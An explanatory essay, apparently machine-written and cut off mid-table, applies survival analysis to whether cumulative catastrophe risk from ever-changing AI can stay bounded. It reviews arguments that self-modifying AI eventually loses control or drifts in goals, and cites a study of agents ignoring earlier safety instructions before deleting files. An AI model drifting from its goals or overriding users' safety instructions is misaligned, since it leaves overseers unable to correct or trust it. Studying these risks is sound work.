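# Whether the total risk of catastrophe can stay bounded while AI systems keep changing

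## Hazard, survival and how small risks add up

Cumulative catastrophic risk is the probability that a system causes an irreversible disaster at some point in its operating life. A dam, a reactor or an AI service can have a very small chance of disaster in any one year but a large chance over several centuries, because the risk recurs every year. AI systems are unusual because developers retrain, update and replace them every few months, the systems help to build their successors, and nobody has set an end date for this process. Whether the total risk can stay below some limit depends on how the risk in each period changes over time.

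The mathematics comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, and from reliability engineering, which applies it to machines. Reliability theory developed mainly as a tool to help nineteenth-century ship and life insurers set profitable premiums, according to *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter in the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Here the event is catastrophe, which the economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, takes to be an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The arithmetic is the same for any other irreversible event.

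### Hazard and survival

Hazard is the probability that the catastrophe happens in a particular period, given that it has not happened before. The period can be a year, a month or a single action. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, uses 20-step episodes and measures the hazard at each step as the chance that an AI agent that has not yet ended its episode ends it at that step.

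The survival probability, S, is the probability that no catastrophe has happened by the end of a period. If h₁ is the hazard in the first year, h₂ in the second and so on, then after n years

S(n) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ).

A system with a constant hazard of 0.1% per year survives one year with probability 0.999 and a century with probability 0.999 to the power of 100, or 0.905, so the risk over 100 years is about 9.5%. Over 1,000 years it is 63%. The half-life, the time at which the probability of survival falls to one half, is about 693 years.

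Multiplying the yearly survival probabilities does not require the years to be independent. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of surviving two years is the chance of surviving the first times the chance of surviving the second given survival of the first. Each factor in the product is conditional on having survived every earlier year, so the factors already account for any dependence between years.

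This is clearer in a case where the years are closely connected. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 50% chance that a system contains a dangerous defect. The hazard is 0.2% every year if it does and zero if it does not, so the first-year hazard is 0.1%, as before. Each safe year is a little evidence that the defect is absent. Given survival so far, the hazard falls to 0.09% by year 101 and 0.024% by year 1,001. Combining these falling hazards using the chain rule gives the correct risk of 43% over 1,000 years. Applying the first-year figure a thousand times would wrongly give 63%, because it assumes a constant hazard. That is an assumption about the system, not part of the chain rule. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, give a smoother version of the same effect. If the hazard is constant but its value is unknown, and the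 uncertainty about it follows a gamma distribution, the expected hazard after t safe years is a/(b + t), where a and b describe the initial uncertainty.

### Cumulative hazard

Adding is easier than multiplying, and for that purpose there is the cumulative hazard, H, the running total of the hazard so far. In continuous time the hazard is a rate, h(t), and H(t) is the area under its curve. In each short interval survival shrinks by the fraction h(t) times the length of the interval. The logarithm of S therefore falls by that amount, and its total fall is H. This gives the relation on which most of the subject rests:

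S(t) = exp(−H(t)), so the risk up to time t is 1 − exp(−H(t)).

For separate periods, the formula is a close approximation when each hazard is small. A thousand years at 0.1% a year give an H of 1, and the formula puts the chance of survival at exp(−1), or 0.3679, compared with 0.3677 from the exact product. H is not a probability and can exceed 1. When H is small, it nearly equals the risk (an H of 0.1 means a risk of 9.5%). As H grows, the risk rises more slowly than H because a system can only be lost once, so an H of 2 means a risk of 86%.

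Gan applies the formula to AI. A hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to an H of 0.12 and a risk of about 11%. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, has proposed capping each leading AI company's hazard at around that level, giving 1% a month as an example. Such a cap limits how fast risk accumulates but not the total. In Gan's scenario, development can last at most 30 months, and a company that stayed at the cap throughout would reach an H of 0.3, a 26% chance of catastrophe. After ten years at the cap, the chance would be 70%.

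### Why the usual measures for repairable equipment do not fit

Engineers describe a system as a set of states, such as working, failed and under repair, with transitions between them. An absorbing state is one that the system can enter but never leave. Catastrophe, as defined above, is an absorbing state, so the two measures that operators of ordinary equipment use most are unsuitable for it.

Availability is the share of time a system works. It equals the mean time to failure divided by the sum of that time and the mean time to repair. A web service with 99.9% availability is down for almost nine hours a year, which its users can tolerate indefinitely, but a system with 99.9% annual survival has a 50% chance of failing permanently within 693 years. When repair is impossible, the repair time is infinite and availability is zero, whatever the hazard. The reliability-software vendor PTC notes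 in its technical manual that long-run availability is non-zero only in models without absorbing states, which are states a system cannot leave.

The other measure, mean time between failures, assumes that there will be another failure. The NIST handbook uses "hazard rate" for the first failure of things that nobody repairs, and "rate of occurrence of failures" for repairable systems. A developer that counts incidents per month, each followed by a fix, is measuring the latter. These counts can be useful because some incidents are precursors of something worse, but they don't measure the hazard of catastrophe.

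The mean time to a first and final failure can mislead. Trivedi and Bobbio (2017), in *Continuous Time Markov Chain*, work out the simplest case, a single component with a constant failure rate λ and an absorbing failed state. Its probability of surviving to time t is exp(−λt), and its mean time to failure is 1/λ. At a failure rate of 0.1% a year, the mean is 1,000 years, but 63% of such systems fail before then. If the hazard can fall towards zero, the mean is uninformative. In the case of the possible defect, half of the systems never fail, so the mean time to failure is infinite even though the lifetime risk is 50%.

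### How hazard changes with age

When engineers plot failure rate against age for many kinds of mechanical and electronic equipment, they repeatedly find a bathtub-shaped curve, which NIST divides into three periods. The failure rate starts high and falls quickly over some weeks or months as manufacturing defects surface. It then stays flat for a long period, in which most systems spend most of their lives. Finally, it rises again as parts wear out.

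The Weibull distribution describes a hazard that falls, stays flat or rises with a single formula:

h(t) = (k/s) × (t/s)^(k − 1), with cumulative hazard H(t) = (t/s)^k.

Here s sets the time scale and k is the shape parameter. The hazard falls with age if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. NIST gives the example of a car's fuel pump with a k of 1.5 and an s of 8,000 hours. At 800 hours of use a year, H after five years is (4,000/8,000)^1.5, or 0.354, and about 30% of the pumps have failed. A constant hazard is memoryless, meaning that the time a system has already survived doesn't change its future risk. If the system with a 0.1% hazard has run safely for 500 years, its half-life from then on is still 693 years.

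*Probability Models in Survival Analysis*, a textbook chapter, gives the removal of bugs from computer programs as an example of a falling hazard. It also warns that the hazard of a population can differ from the hazard of each member, a distinction that is central to a recent dispute about AI agents. The research organisation METR measures how often agents complete tasks that take a human a given time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a constant rate of failure per minute of human working time fitted METR's results well. He withdrew the idea in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves and found that the shape parameter k was below 1 for every model, clustering around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for humans. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord concluded that the agents' hazard falls as they work.

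Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that the data cannot support that conclusion. Tasks differ in difficulty, and the successes that remain at longer durations come mostly from the easy ones. The pooled hazard therefore falls even if the hazard within each task is constant. Simulated data with a constant hazard within every task produced a fitted k of 0.532. The curves set a lower limit on k within a task, so the hazard there could even be rising. Repeated runs of the same task can help separate these explanations, given some further assumptions. These results concern failures at tasks that an agent can attempt again, whereas a catastrophe cannot be rerun.

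The distinction matters a lot for a system that keeps changing. In the example of the possible defect, the hazard fell from 0.1% to 0.024% over a thousand years even though no system had improved, because the long safe record showed that the system probably had no defect. If the operator instead replaces the system every year with one built from scratch, with the same even odds of a defect, the old system's safe record is no evidence about the new one. The hazard then stays at 0.1% a year, and the risk over 1,000 years is 63% instead of 43%.

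### State hazard and step hazard

The danger of running a system is distinct from the danger of changing it. The EA Forum entry *State vs. step risk* traces this distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. State hazard accumulates with the time spent in a condition. A deployed AI model has about twice as many occasions to act against its developers' intentions in two years as in one. Step hazard comes from a transition. When developers replace a model, they take a risk on the new model's unknown properties, whether the old one has been in use for a month or a decade.

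On a graph of survival over time, state hazard appears as a slope and step hazard as a sudden drop. *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, a note written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models the drop as a single impulse of hazard that multiplies survival by a fixed factor. It concludes that a risky transition is worth making early if it lowers the state hazard afterwards and waiting would not make it safer. It adds that a transition that leaves the state hazard unchanged may be worth postponing indefinitely. If a replacement has a step hazard of 1% and cuts the state hazard from 0.1% to 0.05% a year, the lower state hazard offsets the step's addition to H after about 20 years.

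Writers on existential risk usually have one major transition in mind. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats the creation of the first superintelligent AI as a single risky event and therefore says that step risks do not accumulate. They do accumulate for a developer that replaces its model every quarter. If the state hazard is 0.1% a year and the step hazard is 0.1% per replacement, each year has five exposures instead of one. The risk over a century then rises from 9.5% to 39%, and the half-life falls to about 139 years.

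That calculation assigns the same risk to every replacement. In Gan's model, step hazard instead accumulates with each unit of capability gained, however fast or slowly the gain comes. Slowing development therefore adds months of state hazard without reducing step hazard, and a pause stops only the step hazard, for as long as it lasts. Splitting one large upgrade into ten small ones multiplies the step hazard by ten under the first calculation but leaves it unchanged in Gan's model. Real updates probably carry both a fixed risk and a risk that grows with the capability gained.

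### What "bounded" means

Lifetime risk is the probability that a catastrophe ever happens, however long the system runs. It equals 1 − exp(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard over the whole endless future, so it stays below 1 only if H is finite. Many textbooks rule out a finite H from the start. *Probability Models in Survival Analysis* requires every survival curve to fall to zero and every cumulative hazard to grow without limit. This assumes that everything eventually fails, which is reasonable for light bulbs. The Future of Humanity Institute note allows for a finite H by stating that survival tends to zero unless there is a positive probability of surviving indefinitely.

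From here on, "bounded" means that lifetime risk stays below a stated ceiling under 1. This is stricter than requiring lifetime risk to be below 1, which only requires the hazards to have a finite sum. A ceiling of 10% requires the total hazard H to stay under 0.105, and a ceiling of 1% requires it to stay under about 0.01, which a hazard of 0.1% a year reaches in ten years. Whether the risk is acceptable over a finite horizon, such as the next decade or century, is a separate question and can have a different answer.

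| Hazard | Risk within 100 years | Risk within 1,000 years | Lifetime risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% every year | 9.5% | 63% | 100% |
| Even odds of 0.2% every year or none | 9.1% | 43% | 50% |
| 0.1% in the first year, then 1% smaller each year than the year before | 6.1% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 20% in the first year, then none | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Only the steadily shrinking hazard keeps total risk within a 10% ceiling over an endless life. The constant hazard has the highest lifetime risk in the table, but over one century it is less than half as dangerous as the system whose risk all falls in its first year, so someone who cares only about the next hundred years should prefer the constant hazard.

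But finite horizons tend to be renewed. A regulator might approve a system for ten years at a risk of 1%, find after ten safe years that the risk for the next ten is again 1%, and approve it again by the same standard. Over a hundred ten-year periods, the chance that the catastrophe happens is 63%.

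## How fast the hazard must fall

Lifetime risk stays below 1 only if the yearly hazards are summable, meaning that they add up to a finite total over infinitely many years. The hazard can fall every year and approach zero without meeting this condition.

### The summability theorem

If the hazards h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on are each below 1, the chance of surviving forever is above zero when their sum is finite and zero when it is not. A hazard of 1 in any period would make catastrophe certain in that period. The proof uses only school algebra and one inequality.

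Suppose first that the sum is infinite. For any hazard h, 1 − h is at most exp(−h). Multiplying this inequality over n periods gives

S(n) ≤ exp(−(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)).

As the sum grows without limit, the right-hand side shrinks to zero, so the chance of survival does too.

Now suppose the sum is finite. Multiplying out (1 − a)(1 − b) gives 1 − a − b + ab, which is at least 1 − a − b. Repeating this step shows that the chance of surviving any run of periods is at least 1 minus the sum of their hazards. Because the sum is finite, the hazards after some period N add up to less than 1/2. A system that survives through period N therefore has a better than even chance of surviving forever. Its chance of surviving through period N is also positive, because it is a product of finitely many positive numbers. The overall chance of surviving forever is the product of these two chances, so it is positive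 too.

As with the survival formula, the periods need not be independent. In continuous time, survival is possible if and only if the area under the hazard curve is finite (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024, *Existential Risk and Growth*). In their economic model, the hazard falls as society grows richer and buys more safety.

*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the infinite case to AI agents that overlook old safety instructions. In one test, a user asks the agent to back up a file before deleting it, chats about other subjects for 84 messages, and then tells the agent to resume the deletion. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the task but broke the instruction in 12.4% of such cases. At that rate, ten tasks would carry a 73% chance of at least one violation. Shen and colleagues prove that a violation is certain to happen eventually if the hazard at each opportunity,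 whatever has happened before, stays above a sequence with an infinite sum.

Their experiment can't show that this condition would hold in an endless deployment, and they note that restating the instruction or clearing the conversation could break it. They also show that failure isn't certain even if every opportunity carries some risk. If the hazards are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the chance of never failing is about 29%.

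### Where the border lies

Suppose the hazard is 1/2 in the first year, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on. It tends to zero, but when we multiply the yearly chances of survival, each numerator cancels the denominator before it:

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (N − 1)/N = 1/N.

Survival falls to 1% after 99 years and goes on falling towards zero.

If the hazards are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, a system has a 1/2 chance of never failing. The chance of surviving a hazard of 1/n² is (n − 1)/n × (n + 1)/n. From n = 2 to N, the first fractions multiply to 1/N, as before, and the second fractions, 3/2 × 4/3 × … × (N + 1)/N, multiply to (N + 1)/2. The chance of surviving all these hazards is therefore (N + 1)/(2N), which tends to 1/2 as N grows.

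More generally, hazards of 1/n^p have a finite sum if p is greater than 1 and an infinite sum otherwise. Hazards of 1/(n ln n) fall slightly faster than 1/n but still have an infinite sum. Dividing them by another factor of ln n, which gives 1/(n ln² n), makes the sum finite.

| Hazard in period n | Survival to period 1,000,000 | Survival forever |
|---|---|---|
| 1/n, starting at n = 2 | 0.0001% | 0 |
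| 1/(n ln n), starting at n = 3 | 6% | 0 |
| 1/(n ln² n), starting at n = 3 | 35% | 32% |
| 1/n², starting at n = 2 | 50% | 50% |

With hazards of 1/(n ln n), squaring the number of periods halves the chance of survival, so a 6% chance after a million periods becomes 3% after a trillion. The decline is extremely slow but never stops. There is no exact border between safe and unsafe sequences, because for every summable sequence there is another that falls more slowly and is still summable.

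Some of the falling hazards in the previous section fail this test. A Weibull hazard with shape parameter k falls more slowly than 1/t for every k above zero, so H = (t/s)^k grows without limit. Even a k of 0.6, the figure from Hamilton's curves for AI agents, would mean eventual failure if the fit held forever. The gamma-distributed uncertainty described by Schultheis and colleagues gives an expected hazard of a/(b + t), which also has an infinite sum. If the hazard is constant but unknown, the chance of surviving forever equals the probability that the hazard is zero. That probability is zero under a gamma distribution, but it was 50% for the operator in the example of the possible defect.

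### Years at risk

Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, asked what would allow anything, from the data on a hard drive to a civilisation, to last forever. He calls a sequence of annual survival probabilities "survivable" if their endless product is above zero. To compare such sequences, he uses a measure called years at risk: the number of years at the first year's risk that would be as dangerous as the whole endless future. If P₁ is the chance of surviving the first year and P the chance of surviving forever, then

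years at risk = ln P / ln P₁.

The number of years at risk is the total H divided by the first year's contribution to H. If each year contributes b times as much as the year before, this number is 1/(1 − b), which is 2.5 when b is 0.6 and 100 when b is 0.99.

The measure also shows how sensitive lifetime risk is near the border. In Eubanks's example of a slow decline, year n adds an amount proportional to 1/n^(1 + ε) to H. The years at risk are about 1.6 if ε is 1, 10.6 if ε is 0.1, and 101 if ε is 0.01. For a system whose first year adds 0.01 to H, lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the lifetime risk from 10% to 63%. It would take a very long record to tell those two exponents apart.

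Eubanks's main way to make the hazard fall is to make copies. Suppose the owner of some data adds a hard drive every year and replaces any that fail, so that the data are lost in year n only if all n drives fail. If each drive has a 50% chance of failing in a year, independently of the others, the hazards are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the data have a 29% chance of lasting forever, the same as in Shen and colleagues' counterexample. But any constant yearly chance of losing all the drives together, however small, reduces this to zero. Species are a discouraging precedent. Each consists of many copies, but *Survivorship curves and existential risk* reports that species within a family die out at a roughly constant rate, and that in one group of marine microorganisms the rate rises slightly with age.

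Eubanks thinks a single system that modifies itself has a harder task because it must predict its own future behaviour. He appeals to Alan Turing's proof that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program eventually halts. He multiplies the system's chance of survival by 1 − Ω, where Ω is a kind of average probability that a program halts. I put little weight on this step because Ω averages over all programs, not just those that somebody has designed and checked. Eubanks accepts that tools might be able to tell whether most programs that people write will halt. Even if the step were right, it would reduce the chance of survival by a fixed factor and leave it above zero.

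### Exponential decline and the number of copies

An exponentially falling hazard is well within the summable range. If the hazard starts at 1% a year and halves every ten years, the area under its curve is

H = 0.01 × 10/ln 2 = 0.144,

which means a lifetime risk of about 13%. That equals 14.4 years at the initial hazard. Half of the total accrues in the first decade, so delays at the start are expensive. If the hazard stays at 1% for ten years before it begins to halve, H rises to 0.244 and the lifetime risk to 22%. From the same start and with no delay, a 10% ceiling requires the hazard to halve every 7.3 years, and a 1% ceiling requires it to halve about every eight months.

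These figures assume that the system's activity stays the same. If the hazard per running copy halves every ten years but the number of copies doubles every ten years, the total hazard stays at 1% a year. The risk of catastrophe is then 63% after a century, and catastrophe is certain eventually. If the number of copies doubles only every 20 years, the total hazard halves every 20 years and the lifetime risk is 25%.

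The hazard per copy must therefore fall enough faster than exposure grows that the product of the two has a finite sum over time. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, safety measures reduce the hazard in proportion to 1/(1 + t)² while advancing technology multiplies it by (1 + t)^k. The total hazard over time is finite if k is below 1. If k is 1.5, the total is infinite even though the hazard still tends to zero.

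Growth matters over finite horizons too. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models a civilisation in which each of many actors has the same small annual chance of using a technology that destroys it. If the civilisation's median lifetime would be 600 years with a fixed number of actors, increasing that number by 1% a year cuts the median to about 190 years.

The use of AI is growing much faster. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If hazard were proportional to computing power, the hazard per unit of computing power would have to halve about every seven and a half months to keep the total hazard constant. Proportionality may be too pessimistic, because a million copies of one model share its defects, so they aren't a million separate dangers. Growth at this rate must also stop eventually.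 After that, the hazard per copy only needs to have a finite sum over time, but the H already accumulated stays in the total.

Even a very low hazard per copy can be too high when many copies run at once. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million frontier-model agents simultaneously. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* cites the US aviation regulator's limit of a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. If each agent ran continuously at that hourly hazard, together they would be expected to cause about 290 to 1,500 catastrophes a year. Aviation can operate with such a limit because aircraft fly far fewer total hours and losing one does not destroy the rest of the fleet.

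### Hazard floors

A hazard floor is a positive level below which the hazard never falls. With any floor, the hazard summed over all future time is infinite, so catastrophe is certain in the limit. But a low floor may hardly matter over a finite horizon. A floor of 0.001% a year adds about 1% to the risk over 1,000 years and, on its own, would take about 69,000 years to halve the chance of avoiding catastrophe.

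Adding this floor to the hazard that starts at 1% and halves every ten years raises the risk over 1,000 years only from 13% to 14%, and nearly all of that 14% comes from the early decades. Over 100,000 years the risk is 68%, mostly because of the floor. An operator concerned with the next few centuries should therefore work on lowering the initial hazard and making it fall faster before trying to remove such a floor.

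Some risks unrelated to AI keep the hazard from falling to zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural events such as asteroid impacts have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance per year of ending humanity. If the true chance were at that upper limit, humanity would have a half-life of about 600,000 years even if AI were perfectly safe.

A small chance that the hazard has a permanent floor is much less serious than a small floor that is certain to exist. If an operator thinks there is a 5% chance that a system has a permanent hazard of 0.001% a year and a 95% chance that it has none, the lifetime risk is 5%. Each safe year makes the floor less likely, so the expected hazard tends to zero as safe years accumulate. If the operator knows that the floor exists, the lifetime risk is 100%.

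### Ceilings for a finite horizon

If an operator wants the risk over T years to stay below a ceiling c, the largest constant hazard it can accept follows from setting the chance of survival, (1 − h)^T, equal to 1 − c. This gives

h = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/T), or approximately −ln(1 − c)/T.

| Ceiling on total risk | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years | 1 million years | Endless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
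| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0 |
| 10% | 1 in 95 | 1 in 950 | 1 in 9,500 | 1 in 9.5 million | 0 |
| 50% | 1 in 15 | 1 in 145 | 1 in 1,440 | 1 in 1.44 million | 0 |

The entries are hazards per year. Making the horizon ten times longer cuts the acceptable hazard to about a tenth. The horizon can therefore matter more than the ceiling. For example, a 50% ceiling over 1,000 years allows a lower hazard per year than a 1% ceiling over ten years.

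*CENTRY* (2026), a proposed method for monitoring AI risk, similarly splits a total allowed failure probability δ evenly over three types of risk and T future steps, so each type gets δ/(3T) at each step. This allowance shrinks as T grows, and an even split over an endless future would leave nothing for any step.

### Whether the endless horizon is the right standard

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues against framing decisions in terms of cumulative risk over very long periods. If the risk were constant, it would have to be below two in a million per century for humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving another billion years. Many writers put this century's risk at 15–20%. Thorstad adds that people alive today can do little about the risk in distant centuries and should concentrate on the periods they can affect.

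His calculation assumes a constant risk. If the hazard instead starts at 1% and halves every ten years, 97% of the total H comes in the first 50 years, so reducing the lifetime risk and reducing the near-term risk are almost the same task. They become different tasks when the hazard has a floor above zero or exposure keeps growing.

Finite horizons also have a weakness, because someone has to choose where they end. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the risk from unrestrained AI development at 75%, but counts the hazard only until AI outperforms top experts at almost everything. It sets every later hazard to zero, assuming that the danger then ends, for instance because an AI that is still under control can help align its successors. The AI Futures Project's proposed cap of 1% per company per month also depends on a limited period. The cap comes from a target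 of about 40% total risk with three companies, and three companies at the cap for 18 months would reach 42%. If the dangerous period lasted five years, the same cap would allow a risk of 83%.

Observation alone cannot show that the hazard will fall fast enough for its sum over an endless future to stay finite. Any record covers a finite period, and whether the sum converges depends on what the hazard does afterward. Evidence that the hazard will keep falling fast enough has to come from understanding what produces it.

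A regulator can apply a ceiling δ on the total risk over all time to licences that each cover a limited period, by allowing a risk of δ/(n(n + 1)) in the nth period. These amounts are δ/2, δ/6, δ/12 and so on, and they add up to exactly δ over endless periods. Under a 10% ceiling with ten-year licences, the first licence could carry a risk of 5%, the second 1.7% and the third 0.8%. Approving the same 1% risk every decade would eventually exceed the ceiling. This schedule stays within it, but each renewal requires a safer system than the last. The hundredth licence could carry a risk of only 0.001% over its ten years, or about one in a million per year.

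## The argument that endless change makes catastrophe certain

Several writers on AI safety have argued that a system that never stops changing must eventually cause a catastrophe. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Changes to the system continue without end.
2. Each change has some chance of making the system unsafe.
3. That chance, given that all earlier changes turned out safe, does not shrink fast enough to be summable.
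4. Nobody undoes an unsafe change before it leads to catastrophe.
5. Therefore, catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.

The conclusion follows from the premises by the summability theorem. It holds only over an endless horizon and doesn't specify when catastrophe occurs, so the same argument applies to a system that will probably fail next year and to one that will probably last a million years.

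### How Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy put it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considered an AI that rewrites its own code a billion times. He argued that if each rewrite has a "conditionally independent" chance of warping the AI's goals, meaning a chance that remains however well the earlier rewrites went, the total chance of failure is about 1. At one in a million per rewrite, the AI has an even chance of failing within about 693,000 rewrites and almost no chance of getting through a billion. Yudkowsky said that any such probability would have this effect. That is true of an endless series of rewrites, but over a billion rewrites, a chance of one in ten billion per rewrite adds up to only 9.5%.

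Yudkowsky treated the argument as a requirement for designers. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) looked for ways an AI could modify itself without adding a significant new risk each time. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks the task is as impossible as perpetual motion. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* (2024), he compares controlling superintelligence to building a "perpetual safety machine". He says developers may do a good job with the next few models, but the models will keep improving, learning and encountering malicious people, and there is no second chance.

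He repeats the comparison on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), saying that such a machine would have to avoid every mistake, however advanced AI became. He wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence because he thinks a pause is not enough. In Digital Disruption's *Roman Yampolskiy*, he puts the chance of building a perpetual safety machine at "close to zero". When the interviewer asks why he doesn't put the probability of extinction at 100%, he answers that his argument may contain a mistake and that people may decide to build only narrower tools.

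The comparison with perpetual motion is weaker than it sounds, because perpetual motion would break the laws of thermodynamics, while no known law forces the hazards of a changing system to add up to infinity. Operators can also survive any number of slips as long as they recover from each one. An argument about endless time also can't support Yampolskiy's estimate that AI has at least a 99.99% chance of causing human extinction within a century. That estimate requires an average hazard of about 9% a year, which needs separate evidence.

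*Designing for perpetual control*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tries to explain why the hazard would persist. It describes a "perpetual learning machine" that keeps modifying itself in response to the world. Perhaps only a tiny fraction of the paths such a machine could take are safe, in which case it would eventually take an unsafe one. Just as a perpetual motion machine loses energy to its surroundings, this machine would lose its tendency to run as its makers intended. Engineers could add mechanisms to correct the drift, but the post argues that these would fail because of complex evolutionary dynamics.

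The post asserts this last step without deriving it, though much of the argument depends on it. A small fraction of safe paths implies a high risk only if the machine chooses more or less at random. Programmers write working programs every day, even though almost every possible string of characters fails to run. One commenter objected that the same logic would apply to humanity, which is also a perpetual learning machine. The commenter added that greater intelligence brings both greater dangers and greater means of dealing with them, and that the balance is very uncertain.

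### Whether the changes are endless

No machine can run forever, so *Designing for perpetual control* treats endless running as an idealisation, like the perfectly efficient engine that physicists use to think about real ones. In practice, it deals with periods of hundreds of years. Over a finite period, the risk depends on how many changes there are and how dangerous each one is.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks the number of relevant changes is in the "tens", far below a billion. In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he argues that bugs are not catastrophic until AI does most of the work of designing AI, and that few changes matter after that. After ten improvements of 30% each, a system is more than 13 times as good at this work and has made its designers' original efforts obsolete. He estimates that saving up small changes and releasing them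 in batches worth 30% would slow developers down by less than a quarter.

If each change has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, 50 changes carry a total risk of 4.9%, while a billion make catastrophe practically certain. Combining small changes into larger ones helps only if it lowers the risk per unit of progress, for instance because developers can check one large change more thoroughly than a thousand small ones.

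Christiano's count covers the changes for which today's designers are responsible. Later systems will presumably keep changing, and their changes count towards lifetime risk too. *Designing for perpetual control* reports a friend's comment on a draft that people would have to align the first general AI, then a more advanced one, then one more advanced still, without end. The post also counts changes that the outside world makes to the machine's parts, so freezing the system's code would not stop every change.

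### Proof as a way to avoid a fresh risk

Yudkowsky answered this argument by denying that every change must bring a new risk. If each change rests on a separate judgement that could be wrong, the chances of error add up. They don't add up over the steps of a mathematical proof, because each line follows from earlier lines. If the axioms are true, the conclusion is true, however many steps the proof has.

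Suppose an AI changes itself only after proving from its axioms that the change is safe, and there is a 1% chance that the axioms are false. If the proofs are valid and the hardware works, the total risk is at most 1% even after a billion changes, because every proof relies on the same axioms.

Yudkowsky took chip design as his model. Engineers use computer-checked proofs to verify a chip with 155 million transistors because they cannot patch it after it leaves the factory. An AI that edits its own code also works inside a chip, which is far more predictable than the outside world. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff thought statistical testing, such as measuring average performance on a set of problems, was unsuitable for changes that could cause a catastrophic failure, for instance by altering how an AI represents its goals.

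Current practice relies on testing anyway. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes recent coding agents that edit their own code. These agents produce a tree of modified versions, usually by building on the ones that score higher on software engineering benchmarks. A high score is evidence that a version codes well, but each new version adds another chance that the score misses something dangerous.

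Proof also has limits. Danielle Fong, replying to Yudkowsky in an online discussion, accepted that an AI could more or less prove how an upgrade changes one part of itself in isolation. She doubted that this would show the upgrade was an improvement once that part interacted with the rest of the AI and an unpredictable environment. A cryptography researcher in another discussion recalled a theorem from a major peer-reviewed journal that turned out to be false when a student tried to implement it. Hardware faults can also corrupt a correct program. If such errors occur at a constant rate, they bring back the recurring risk that the proof removed.

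### The Löbian obstacle

An AI that relies on proof runs into a further difficulty when it wants to build a successor that reasons as it does. The AI cannot foresee everything the successor will prove, so it needs a general assurance that for every statement φ,

if the successor can prove φ, then φ is true.

To trust a successor that uses the same axioms, an AI would have to prove that anything provable from those axioms is true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that if a system of this kind can prove "if φ is provable here, then φ is true", it can already prove φ. A system that could prove this for every φ could therefore prove every statement, including false ones, so a consistent AI can't do this. It could still trust a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

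Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle. They study "tiling" agents, which approve building agents very similar to themselves, so that the same pattern repeats in each generation. They found technical ways to avoid the obstacle for agents that reason by logic, but left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide whether to modify itself. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. They sketch conditions under which such agents would keep their properties over time while choosing the actions with the best expected results.

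Christiano doubts that the problem needs a special solution. People have no formal proof that their reasoning is sound, and trust it to the extent that experience has shown it to be reliable. He expects an AI with human-level judgement to assess a possible successor the way it would assess anything else. This avoids Löb's theorem but gives up the advantage of proof, because each judgement based on experience has some chance of being wrong. The total risk therefore depends again on whether that chance falls.

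### Whether an abler system becomes more careful

In a 2013 online discussion of MIRI's research, one participant pointed out that failure chances of 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and so on add up to less than 2%. Another asked what would make the chances fall like that. The second participant accepted that people or weaker AIs could in principle solve the self-modifying system's problems for it over a long time, but thought this would take implausible amounts of help and time. They also found it absurd that anyone could know enough about either to assign such probabilities.

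The system's own growing ability is one possible reason for the risk per change to fall. An AI with more computing power can spend more of it on checking each change, and a developer could require this by demanding stronger evidence for each successive change. But a more capable AI won't necessarily be more careful. It might accept a one-in-ten-billion chance of corrupting its goals at every change and use the computing power it saved for something else. The total risk would then stay modest for a long time but still approach certainty as the changes continued.

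Christiano replies that an AI with accurate beliefs and human values would, by definition, strike the right balance between reliability and efficiency. But even if it does so at every step, the risks may not have a finite sum. If every change promises a large benefit, the same small risk can look worth taking each time, and those risks add up without limit. Christiano also points out that competitors who let their systems' values drift may get ahead of developers who wait for high confidence before making a change, which creates pressure to be less careful. He thinks developers could have AI systems do the work of making changes reliably, but this helps only if those systems are already trustworthy.

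How much care is enough depends on the horizon. In each row of this table, the first change has a 1% chance of catastrophe.

| Risk of the nth change | Risk over a billion changes | Lifetime risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | practically 100% | 100% |
| 1% divided by n | 19% | 100% |
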